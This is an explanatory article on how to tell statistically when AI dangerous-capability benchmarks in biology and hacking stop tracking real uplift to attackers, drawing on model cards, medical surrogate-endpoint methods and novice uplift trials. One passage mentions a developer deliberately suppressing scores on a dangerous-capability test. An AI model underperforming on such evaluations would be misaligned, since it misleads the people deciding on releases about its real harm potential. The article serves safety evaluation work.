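# Statistical signals that a capability benchmark has stopped tracking real harm potential

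## What it means for a benchmark to stop tracking harm potential

AI developers and regulators have to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network. Measuring this directly is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so they rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark quickly. A benchmark score is informative about attacks only while it rises and falls with how much the model would actually help an attacker. New training methods, new tools around the model or a new way of marking can break that link, and the scores may still look normal afterwards. The statistical methods described here are meant to detect such a break.

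### From a score to a release decision

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a well-documented case of the inference. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and retrain it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, since a determined attacker could do the same. They ran it on four biology tests, covering unwritten laboratory knowledge, errors in protocols, troubleshooting and the planning of biological attacks. The retrained model beat OpenAI's earlier model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b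 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or in hacking. That conclusion was an important factor in the release, though not the only one.

No novice took part in those four tests, so the conclusion about novices rests on scores and on the belief that a model with such scores cannot help a novice very much. Each test served as a proxy benchmark, a cheap, repeatable test whose score stands in for an outcome that is too expensive or dangerous to measure often. Here that outcome is harm potential, or how much a model could raise a person's or an automated system's chance of causing serious harm.

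The reasoning is an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the dangerous task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then designs safe substitute tasks that any model able to carry out the real strategies could pass. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after further training on them, and that the training was good enough to bring out whatever ability the model had. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers. Few developers write all of this down. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that developers rely on low scores implicitly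 (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*).

The simple form of the argument no longer works for strong open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model Beam scored 48.5% on a 200-question molecular biology test, where 33% already beats the median expert. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because it judges that the model brings no material change relative to similar open models. It also warns that scores on this test do not show whether a model can improve a user's experimental work. The comparative argument depends on benchmarks as heavily as the older one did, because it assumes that they rank models roughly by harm potential.

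### The chain from score to harm

Judging potential harm from a benchmark score takes three inferences. The first is from the score to the model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone makes a proper effort to get it to perform through prompting, tools or extra training, which is known as elicitation. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the attack-planning test because it refused to answer, but after retraining it passed the human expert baseline. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a similar case from hacking. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory-overflow flaws in one benchmark, and 71% at the first attempt once researchers gave it better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. A score can also overstate capability because test items resemble the model's training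 data, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out.

The second inference is from capability to uplift, which is how much more successful the same people or tools are at a task with the model than without it. A capable model may give little uplift. For example, ProtocolQA, a common biology test, asks models to find errors that its designers planted in published protocols, but Ho and Berg (2025) observe in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model's score alone does not show uplift, which is why *ABC-Bench* (2026) lists precisely specified human baselines among its principles for designing biosecurity tests.

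Uplift alone is not enough to cause harm, because an attacker also needs materials, a laboratory, manual skill and the will to go through with it. Ho and Berg found that developers' tests covered laboratory access marginally at best, and hands-on skill hardly at all. They did not think this proved the sceptics right, since many people already have access to laboratories.

Researchers rarely measure the last two links, mostly for practical reasons. They can check a proxy benchmark against an anchor study, a realistic but costly measurement such as a randomized trial. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a well-powered uplift trial costs millions. It expects that researchers might repeat such trials once a year, while new models arrive every few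 months. *BioTIER* (2026) also gives ethical limits as one reason why trials cannot replace tests of the model itself. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so even a trial uses a stand-in task, and its participants lack a terrorist's motives. Actual attacks would be better evidence, though it could take years to establish whether AI made the difference.

As a result, few benchmarks have any recorded connection to outcomes. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found few attempts to calibrate them against anything outside the test. Many of those benchmarks concern refusals, bias or toxic language, so the finding applies only loosely to tests of dangerous skills. But SecureBio, which helps build and run tests of dangerous skills, concedes that the link between test performance and harm potential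 "is poorly understood".

### Five ways the relationship can fail

Let B be the benchmark score and H the outcome of an anchor study, for example the number of percentage points by which a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task. H is then a measure of uplift, the furthest point along the chain that a study can normally reach. While the proxy works,

H = f(B) + error,

where f is a line or curve fitted to models for which both numbers exist, and the error covers everything about H that B leaves out. The fitted link, recorded together with its usual error while the proxy is still trusted, is the baseline relationship.

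Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline relationship is f(B) = 2 + 0.2B, with a usual error of about 3 points either way. A model that scores 50 should then add 12 points to novices' success. If a trial finds 20, the residual, which is the observed outcome minus the predicted outcome, is +8. Proxy breakdown is a change after which the baseline relationship no longer predicts the anchor outcome within its stated error. It can take five forms.

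| Form | What changes | Example, with the same invented baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in level | f moves up or down by the same amount at every score | Attackers get better scaffolding than testers use, and every model adds 8 points more than predicted. |
| Change in slope | Each extra point of B goes with more, or less, H than before | Models learn to coach a novice through a procedure, and each point of score now adds 0.4 to uplift instead of 0.2. |
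| Growing scatter | f is right on average, but the errors are larger | Some developers train on test-like questions and others do not, so models that score 50 add anything from 3 to 21 points. |
| Loss of rank order | A higher B no longer means a higher H | A model drilled on exam questions scores 70 and adds 8 points, while one trained on long practical tasks scores 50 and adds 18. |
| Ceiling on B | B has no room left to rise, but H does | Two successive models both score 97, and the first adds 21 points while the second adds 35. |

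These forms can occur together, and a check that catches one may miss another. Correlation, for example, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. Near +1, models with high scores reliably have high outcomes; near 0, the score is almost no help in predicting the outcome. A correlation check would miss an 8-point rise in every model's H, because adding the same amount to every value leaves the correlation between B and H unchanged.

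This matters because the field defines a good proxy partly by correlation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a proxy task as one that evaluators can feasibly run and on which performance is correlated with the dangerous capability. For the task to be adequate, the paper also requires that a score below the threshold implies that the threat is of no concern. That threshold depends on the level of f. If a developer tolerates an uplift of 10 points, any model scoring below 40 passes under the baseline above. After the shift of 8 points, a model that scores 40 adds 18, and the safe threshold drops to zero even though the correlation is unchanged.

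Checking the average residual does not reveal growing scatter. The average stays near zero, so f looks sound, even when its prediction for any single model has become too imprecise to use. Loss of rank order especially weakens comparative claims like Reflection AI's. Ceilings are already common. Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that two of the three biology benchmarks that developers used most were largely saturated. Scores on a saturated test are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong models, though it can still identify a weak one.

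The baseline can also mislead when the link between scores and harm potential has not changed. SecureBio warns of threshold effects, where a steady rise in scores leads to a sudden jump in usefulness, as happened when coding agents became good enough for everyday software work. If f always had a bend at a score of 80 and nobody had tested a model above 60, the first model to score well above 80 will produce a large residual. This is a failure of extrapolation, but the consequences are much the same for whoever decides on the release.

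### False reassurance and false alarm

A proxy can understate or overstate a model's harm potential. Understating it gives false reassurance, and the residual is positive. Refusals and poor elicitation tend to cause this error, as would a developer deliberately suppressing scores on a dangerous-capability test. Leaked test questions and training aimed at the test cause the proxy to overstate harm potential, which produces a false alarm.

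SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly restricting a safe one, and for catastrophic risks this seems right. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain weapons. If the worry was unfounded, the safeguards meant some extra security work and inconvenience to users, and Anthropic could relax them later. A developer that wrongly clears an open-weight model cannot reverse the mistake, because copies stay in circulation.

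The difference in cost determines how much doubt should be enough to act on. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, and let C_R and C_A be the costs of false reassurance and false alarm. Precaution has the lower expected cost whenever

p > C_A / (C_A + C_R).

If false reassurance does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once there is about a 1% chance that the proxy has stopped tracking harm potential. Judging that the proxy is "probably still fine" is therefore not enough to justify skipping them.

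Researchers disagree somewhat about what a low score shows. Wallace and colleagues write that poor performance on their hacking tests is "a strong indicator" of missing skills, whereas good performance does not guarantee that a model has reached High. Ho and Berg take a similar view of biology. Barnett and Thiergart object that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was complete. But they accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only find what attackers could find. A low score would then count as evidence, provided that the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would and that the baseline relationship still holds. Clymer and colleagues would add a safety margin so that a modest improvement in scaffolding does not overturn the conclusion.

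Monitoring can raise false alarms, where a statistical signal suggests that a benchmark has stopped tracking harm potential when it still does. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary anchor study, which costs millions of dollars, and people who see too many false alarms will start to ignore the signals.

### Two kinds of evidence

Evidence that a benchmark has stopped tracking harm potential comes either from comparison with an anchor study or from patterns among the benchmarks alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly distinguishes predictive validity (whether scores support claims about future or deployed behaviour) from convergent and discriminant evidence (whether a test relates as expected to tests of similar and different things).

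The comparison with an anchor bears most directly on the question because only it yields a residual. But anchors are scarce, and SecureBio counted only one biology trial as large enough. To learn more from such trials, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", much as vaccine researchers use easily measured immune markers in place of clinical outcomes. If participants in a trial failed because the model missed a common laboratory pitfall, a benchmark task on that pitfall could show whether the next model misses it too.

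Analysts can compare benchmark scores for almost every new model with little extra work. They can check whether two virology tests still rank models alike, or whether a single question has become easy for models that are otherwise weak. When there are many benchmarks, analysts usually summarize the scores with principal components, which are computed from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences while being uncorrelated with the first. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, the first component roughly measures general ability.

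If a virology test used to follow this component and then stops following it, the test has probably begun to measure something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cautions that models used to extract capabilities from benchmark scores must allow for measurement error, or the capabilities they extract will partly reflect quirks of the particular benchmarks. Because the table does not include H, the departure cannot by itself show whether harm potential has risen or fallen.

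## Recording the relationship while the benchmark still works

Proxy breakdown is a departure from an earlier relationship between benchmark scores and real harm potential, so analysts can detect it only if someone recorded that relationship beforehand. In a new hypothetical example, five models have both a benchmark score and an anchor study.

| Benchmark score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
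| Uplift (percentage points) | 4 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 19 |

The best-fitting straight line is uplift = 0.38 × score − 7. If a sixth model scores 80, the line predicts an uplift of 23.4 points. If a trial then finds 32, the residual is +8.6. An analyst who never recorded the line would probably fit one to all six results. The latest result would pull that line up, shrinking the residual there to +4.1. The relationship therefore has to be recorded before the new result arrives. The record should include the outcome the anchor studies measure, the models they cover, the curve linking the two measurements and the size of residual that will count as an alarm.

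### The anchor outcome and its scale

An anchor study can measure several outcomes, and each has its own relationship with the benchmark. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks with either a model or only a search engine, and specialists graded the plans. Under the framework, evaluators must define beforehand who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan must cover and what counts as material uplift. These definitions affected the verdict. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Evaluators would therefore need separate baselines for instruction quality and planning uplift.

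Who performs the task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but models working alone often beat them. Novice uplift therefore depends partly on how well people use a model, and it could rise at every benchmark score because people get better at prompting. A threat from an automated system with no novice involved needs its own baseline.

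*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing performance with the model by performance without it, since a ratio has no units and allows comparison between studies. But ratios and differences can rank models differently by risk. A model that raises success from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5 and adds 4 percentage points, while one that raises it from 20% to 60% has a ratio of 3 and adds 40 points. The ratio is also infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. The paper treats that case as a flag for a new capability, which is sensible as a warning, but an analyst cannot fit a line through an infinite value, so percentage points are safer for a baseline. Whatever the scale, the record should include the number of participants and successes in each group so that later analysts can convert the results.

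### The models measured on both

A line fitted to only a handful of models is useful only if their scores are far apart. The five models in the example span 40 points. If they had all scored between 46 and 54, with the same scatter around the same line, the margin of error at a score of 80 would be about 17 points either way instead of 5.

Choosing models carefully can therefore make up for some of the missing data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted models' performance on harder tasks from their scores on standard benchmarks. They used a formula from experimental design to pick the models that would minimize the expected prediction error, and predictions based on 12 models were about as accurate as those based on all 47. The saving was modest because benchmarks are cheap to run, but in anchor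 studies each model left out can save the cost of a trial.

Analysts should also decide which models to pool before they fit anything, because combining different groups can create a misleading correlation. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) is about when a company can release a change to an AI product based on test scores, without an experiment on users. The paper constructs two groups of changes. Within each group, scores carry no information about the outcome, yet the squared correlation for the pooled data is 0.81. This can happen whenever one group is higher on both measures, and pooling older chat models with newer reasoning models could easily have the same effect.

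Sampling error is another reason to keep the raw counts. Suppose a trial puts 100 people in each group and finds success rates of 20% with the model and 10% without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 5 points. Reducing that to 1.1 points, the scatter in the invented example, would take about 2,000 people per group. Real baselines will be much noisier than the one in that example.

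Noise can also make a good proxy look poor. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, but errors in measuring both the proxy and the outcome reduce the observed figure to 0.24. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling variances before calculating the correlation. Without this correction, analysts who later run larger trials might think the relationship had strengthened when only their measurements had improved.

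### A line or a curve

A straight line is easy to fit and explain, but it cannot hold at every score. The one in the example gives negative uplift for any score below about 18, and a steep enough line would eventually give an uplift of more than 100 points. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, an S shape that starts flat, rises and levels off at a ceiling. Ruan and colleagues used this curve and found that it smoothly described several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

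Five results, rather than dozens, are rarely enough to determine the shape of the relationship. A logistic curve that levels off at 25 points fits the example almost as well as the straight line does (the squared residuals sum to 3.8 for the curve and 3.6 for the line). At a score of 80, the predictions are still close, at 21.9 points for the curve and 23.4 for the line. At 100, the curve predicts 24.2 and the line 31.0. A ceiling is plausible if most novices fail for lack of manual skill, which better advice might not fix. With so few results, it is reasonable to use the line as the main baseline, provided the record also includes the curve and the gap between their predictions.

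Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a weighted sum of several benchmark scores, with the weights estimated from earlier human trials. But each benchmark added to the formula leaves less data for estimating the error. Five models and three benchmarks would leave a single degree of freedom, meaning one independent piece of information for that estimate, so the interval around any prediction would be too wide to use.

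Analysts can test the chosen form before relying on it by fitting it to the weaker models and predicting the results of the strongest. Ruan and colleagues did this with 47 weaker and 30 stronger models. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate. In the invented data, fitting the form to every model except the one that scored 70 predicts an uplift of 20.5 for that model, and the measured uplift was 19. This is weak evidence for the form, because the interval around the prediction is wide and any result from 12.6 to 28.4 would have passed.

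### Why the prediction interval widens

The baseline needs a stated error as well as a line. The residuals in the example are −0.4, 0.8, −1.0, 1.2 and −0.6, and their squares sum to 3.6. Fitting a slope and an intercept uses up two of the five degrees of freedom, so the residual standard deviation is √(3.6/3), or about 1.1 points. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the next anchor result 95% of the time if the relationship still holds. For a model with score x it is

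predicted uplift ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S),

where s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of models, x̄ is their mean score (here 50) and S is the sum of the squared distances of their scores from that mean (here 1,000). The multiplier t allows for having estimated s from very little data. With three degrees of freedom it is 3.18, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

The 1 under the square root represents the scatter of a single new result, and 1/n represents uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term represents uncertainty about the slope. The effect of a small error in the slope is minor near the middle of the data and grows with distance from it.

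| Score | Last term under the root | Predicted uplift | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 12.0 | 8.2 to 15.8 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 15.2 to 24.0 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 to 28.4 |
| 90 | 1.6 | 27.2 | 21.4 to 33.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 31.0 | 24.3 to 37.7 |

A frontier model nearly always falls in the lower rows of such a table, because it scores higher than its predecessors and the finished anchor studies cover only those predecessors. An analyst who took two residual standard deviations either side of 23.4 would get an interval of 21.2 to 25.6, which is less than half the proper width and would raise far too many alarms. Even the proper interval assumes that the line is straight and that the scatter is the same at every score. If the true relationship bends beyond 70, the interval will be in the wrong place.

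### Fixing the alarm threshold in advance

Several alarm rules are defensible for the model that scores 80. One is to raise an alarm when the result falls outside the 95% interval, which on the dangerous side means an uplift above 28.4. An analyst who cares only about false reassurance could put the whole 5% on that side, which would lower the threshold to 27.1. Accepting a false alarm one time in five would lower it to 25.0. If the trial then finds an uplift of 27.5, the first rule gives no alarm and the other two do. A developer that wanted to release the model would have a reason to prefer the first rule, and could justify it as standard practice after seeing the result.

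False reassurance does more harm than a false alarm, which is a good reason to choose one of the lower thresholds. A lower threshold will produce more false alarms, so the people who will have to investigate them should agree to it beforehand.

The record should state both the alarm threshold for drift and the limit on acceptable harm, because they are different. An uplift of 24 points would be almost exactly what the baseline predicted, so it would be no evidence that the benchmark had stopped tracking harm potential, but it could still be far too much for a safe release.

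In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that rankings of AI agents on public leaderboards transfer poorly to new conditions. They set a useful example by committing to numerical criteria that could refute this claim. One criterion is that the rank correlation between familiar and new conditions must be below 0.85 in at least two of three kinds of test. They promise to publish the position as refuted if the results of a controlled experiment do not meet their criteria. For uplift studies, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes host a secure registry, where researchers could lodge their plans before collecting data without disclosing sensitive protocols to the public.

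### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on a very similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Using one makes trials shorter and cheaper. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for a valid surrogate, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists as four conditions. The treatment must improve both the surrogate and the clinical outcome, and the two must be correlated. Finally, the treatment's effect on the outcome must become statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate, which implies that the whole benefit passes through the surrogate.

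That last condition is very demanding, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "probably unrealistic". It is also hard to test. An effect can look insignificant just because the trial has too few patients, and *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites this lack of power as a main reason researchers began to pool trials.

Buyse and colleagues developed the best-known method of pooling in 2000. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that it separates two questions: whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Trial-level R-squared measures the second relationship. It is the share of the variation between trials in the effect on the outcome that the effect on the surrogate accounts for.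 A value of 1 means the surrogate effect predicts the outcome effect perfectly, and 0 means it does not help predict it.

A drug trial shows why both questions matter. Patients with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes the test of this practice. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, had already improved. Patients then received either a drug or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

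In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that the standard ways of validating a surrogate cannot fully rule this out. According to Weir and Taylor, a surrogate can fail because it accompanies the disease without causing the outcome, because it lies on only one of several causal pathways, or because the treatment does harm by a route unrelated to the disease.

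The same thing could happen with a dangerous-capability benchmark. A developer might remove virology papers from a model's training data and, in the same release, make the model much better at coaching people through practical work. Its score on a virology exam would fall. Across earlier models, lower scores went with lower uplift, but novices would now get more help than before.

### What carries over to AI

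Trial-level R-squared transfers fairly naturally if each anchor study is treated as a clinical trial. Prentice's criteria do not transfer well, because testing them requires measuring the surrogate and the outcome in the same patients, whereas a benchmark measures a model's answers and an uplift trial measures what people do. Schultzberg makes the same objection for commercial products.

Medicine's surrogate threshold effect is also useful here. It is the smallest improvement in a surrogate from which researchers can conclude that the outcome will improve too. The safety equivalent would be the highest benchmark score at which the upper end of the prediction interval stays within the tolerated uplift. If the limit is 10 points, models scoring up to about 44 would pass based on the line in the example, but using the interval lowers the cut-off to about 33. If the relationship is weak, there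 may be no usable cut-off. Schultzberg tested the threshold method on 183 pairs of news headlines, using a language model's ratings of clarity to predict clicks. The fitted rule required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline still needed a live test.

Medicine requires a stronger relationship than some AI proposals do. Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for R-squared is at least 0.72. The five invented models have an R-squared of 0.98, but with so few points a standard approximation puts the lower end at about 0.67, so they would not qualify. Vaccaro and colleagues give an R-squared above 0.25 as an example of strong enough prediction when safe tasks stand in for dangerous ones. That seems too low for release decisions, since an R-squared of 0.25 reduces the typical prediction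 error by only about 13% compared with ignoring the proxy. Medicine does not always meet its own standards. Weir and Taylor cite a review of American cancer drug approvals based on surrogates, which found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of the approvals.

The greatest difference is the number of trials. Medical researchers can often pool many trials of similar drugs for the same disease. No study in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public uplift studies lists results for more than three models, and the tasks and scoring vary so much that pooling them would be hard to defend. Even a hundred comparisons may be too few for a reliable rule. In Schultzberg's simulations, where the target was to keep harmful releases to 5% of those approved on scores alone, one in five rules fitted to 100 past changes exceeded that rate, compared with 6% of rules fitted to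 400.

New drugs in a class also tend to resemble the old ones more closely than a new frontier model resembles its predecessors. Medical researchers can eventually check a surrogate against deaths, whereas AI researchers can use a baseline relationship only to predict the results of the next anchor study.

Schultzberg points out that once a team starts approving changes on scores alone, it stops collecting outcomes for those changes, so the relationship between scores and outcomes can weaken there unnoticed, which is a particular concern for safety. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of the approved changes anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. Unless the spot checks include models with reassuring scores, they will miss the cases where the benchmark is falsely reassuring. A developer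 that can afford only one trial a year cannot usefully sample at random, but it can commit to a trial date and a rule for choosing the model before it sees the scores.

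## What anchor studies in biology have found

The two most informative biology anchors so far are studies of novices using AI models from 2025, and their results appear to conflict. In a physical laboratory, access to models made no detectable difference to how many people finished the work. On computer-based biology tasks, access raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold. Neither study can show that benchmarks have stopped tracking harm potential, although the contrast could easily be read that way.

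### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial described next. It was unclear how much such models would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran to test this.

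The trial enrolled 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. After everyone had a four-hour introduction to language models, 77 people were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants then worked in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

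Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions and only safety training. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The team registered its plans in advance, and the assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

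4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. With so few completions, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The P value, the probability of a difference at least this large in the models' favour if they had no effect, was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value fell to 0.025. The team tested only for a benefit from the models, and testing for a difference in either direction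 would roughly double these P values. They also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. The result is suggestive but needs confirmation.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

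The team added this analysis after the planned ones, so it deserves less weight, but it limits how large the average benefit could have been. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers. They also ask researchers to test whether an effect lies within stated bounds instead of just reporting "no significant difference". By their example, the trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial does not rule out a doubling, which is well inside the interval and would still worry some people.

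The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face and added others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But they could not study the subject or consult models between sessions. Because participants chose which tasks to attempt and could start on virus production only after succeeding with cells, the effect of models on any single task is uncertain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

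### Progress short of completion

Completion is a crude measure when almost everyone fails, so the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of DNA assembly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 out of 17. Both counts overstate the evidence because the steps in a task are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to reappear at every later step.

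A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached. For each of the four tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped people get further. In cell culture, the model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

Partial progress is a useful measure in an anchor study because it can change before the completion rate does. If a later generation of models got many more people to the second-to-last step, the completion rate might not change, but the next generation would need to provide much less additional help for those people to finish. The measure's weakness is that a person who gets halfway has made nothing dangerous.

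### Why high scores brought little help

One of the two main explanations Hong and colleagues offer is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard for a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can usually spot a poor answer and ask a better question. A novice may not be able to do either. Some knowledge is also easier to show than to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model.

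The other explanation is poor elicitation by the participants. Some barely used the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Better training might have helped, but participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without increasingly believed that models would have helped. The two explanations are compatible, because benchmarks may overstate how much models help untrained novices while the trial understates what practised users could do.

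A later study by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. It adds a third explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice. The DNA assembly task began with a choice that participants could make on a computer, so models should have been able to help. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used an incorrect combination in their last attempt. Four more chose the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

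The success rate at the manual stage could thus be as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% that the original coding implies (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who planned well may also have been better at the bench. Even so, poor manual skill cannot explain a wrong answer to a computational question. Active Site had chosen the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of this kind of DNA assembly. Some of the gap between scores and uplift therefore arose at the first step, between the score and what the model could do for a real user.

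Poorly worded questions probably contributed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. They also report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. These improvements are a reason to expect more uplift from the newer models, though correct advice will help only if novices can understand it and carry it out.

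### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, many of them existing benchmarks. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without models, and the longest task had a 13-hour limit.

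The best-known result from Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies. Their abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. This fits the adjusted accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report, about 5% without models and over 17% with them. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with models. The benefit is still clear, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87.

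Novices using models sometimes outscored experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had beaten 94% of experts, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices who worked without AI. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models averaged 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. This was also only about half the 49.2% that the best model scored alone, so much of the models' ability was lost when novices used them to answer.

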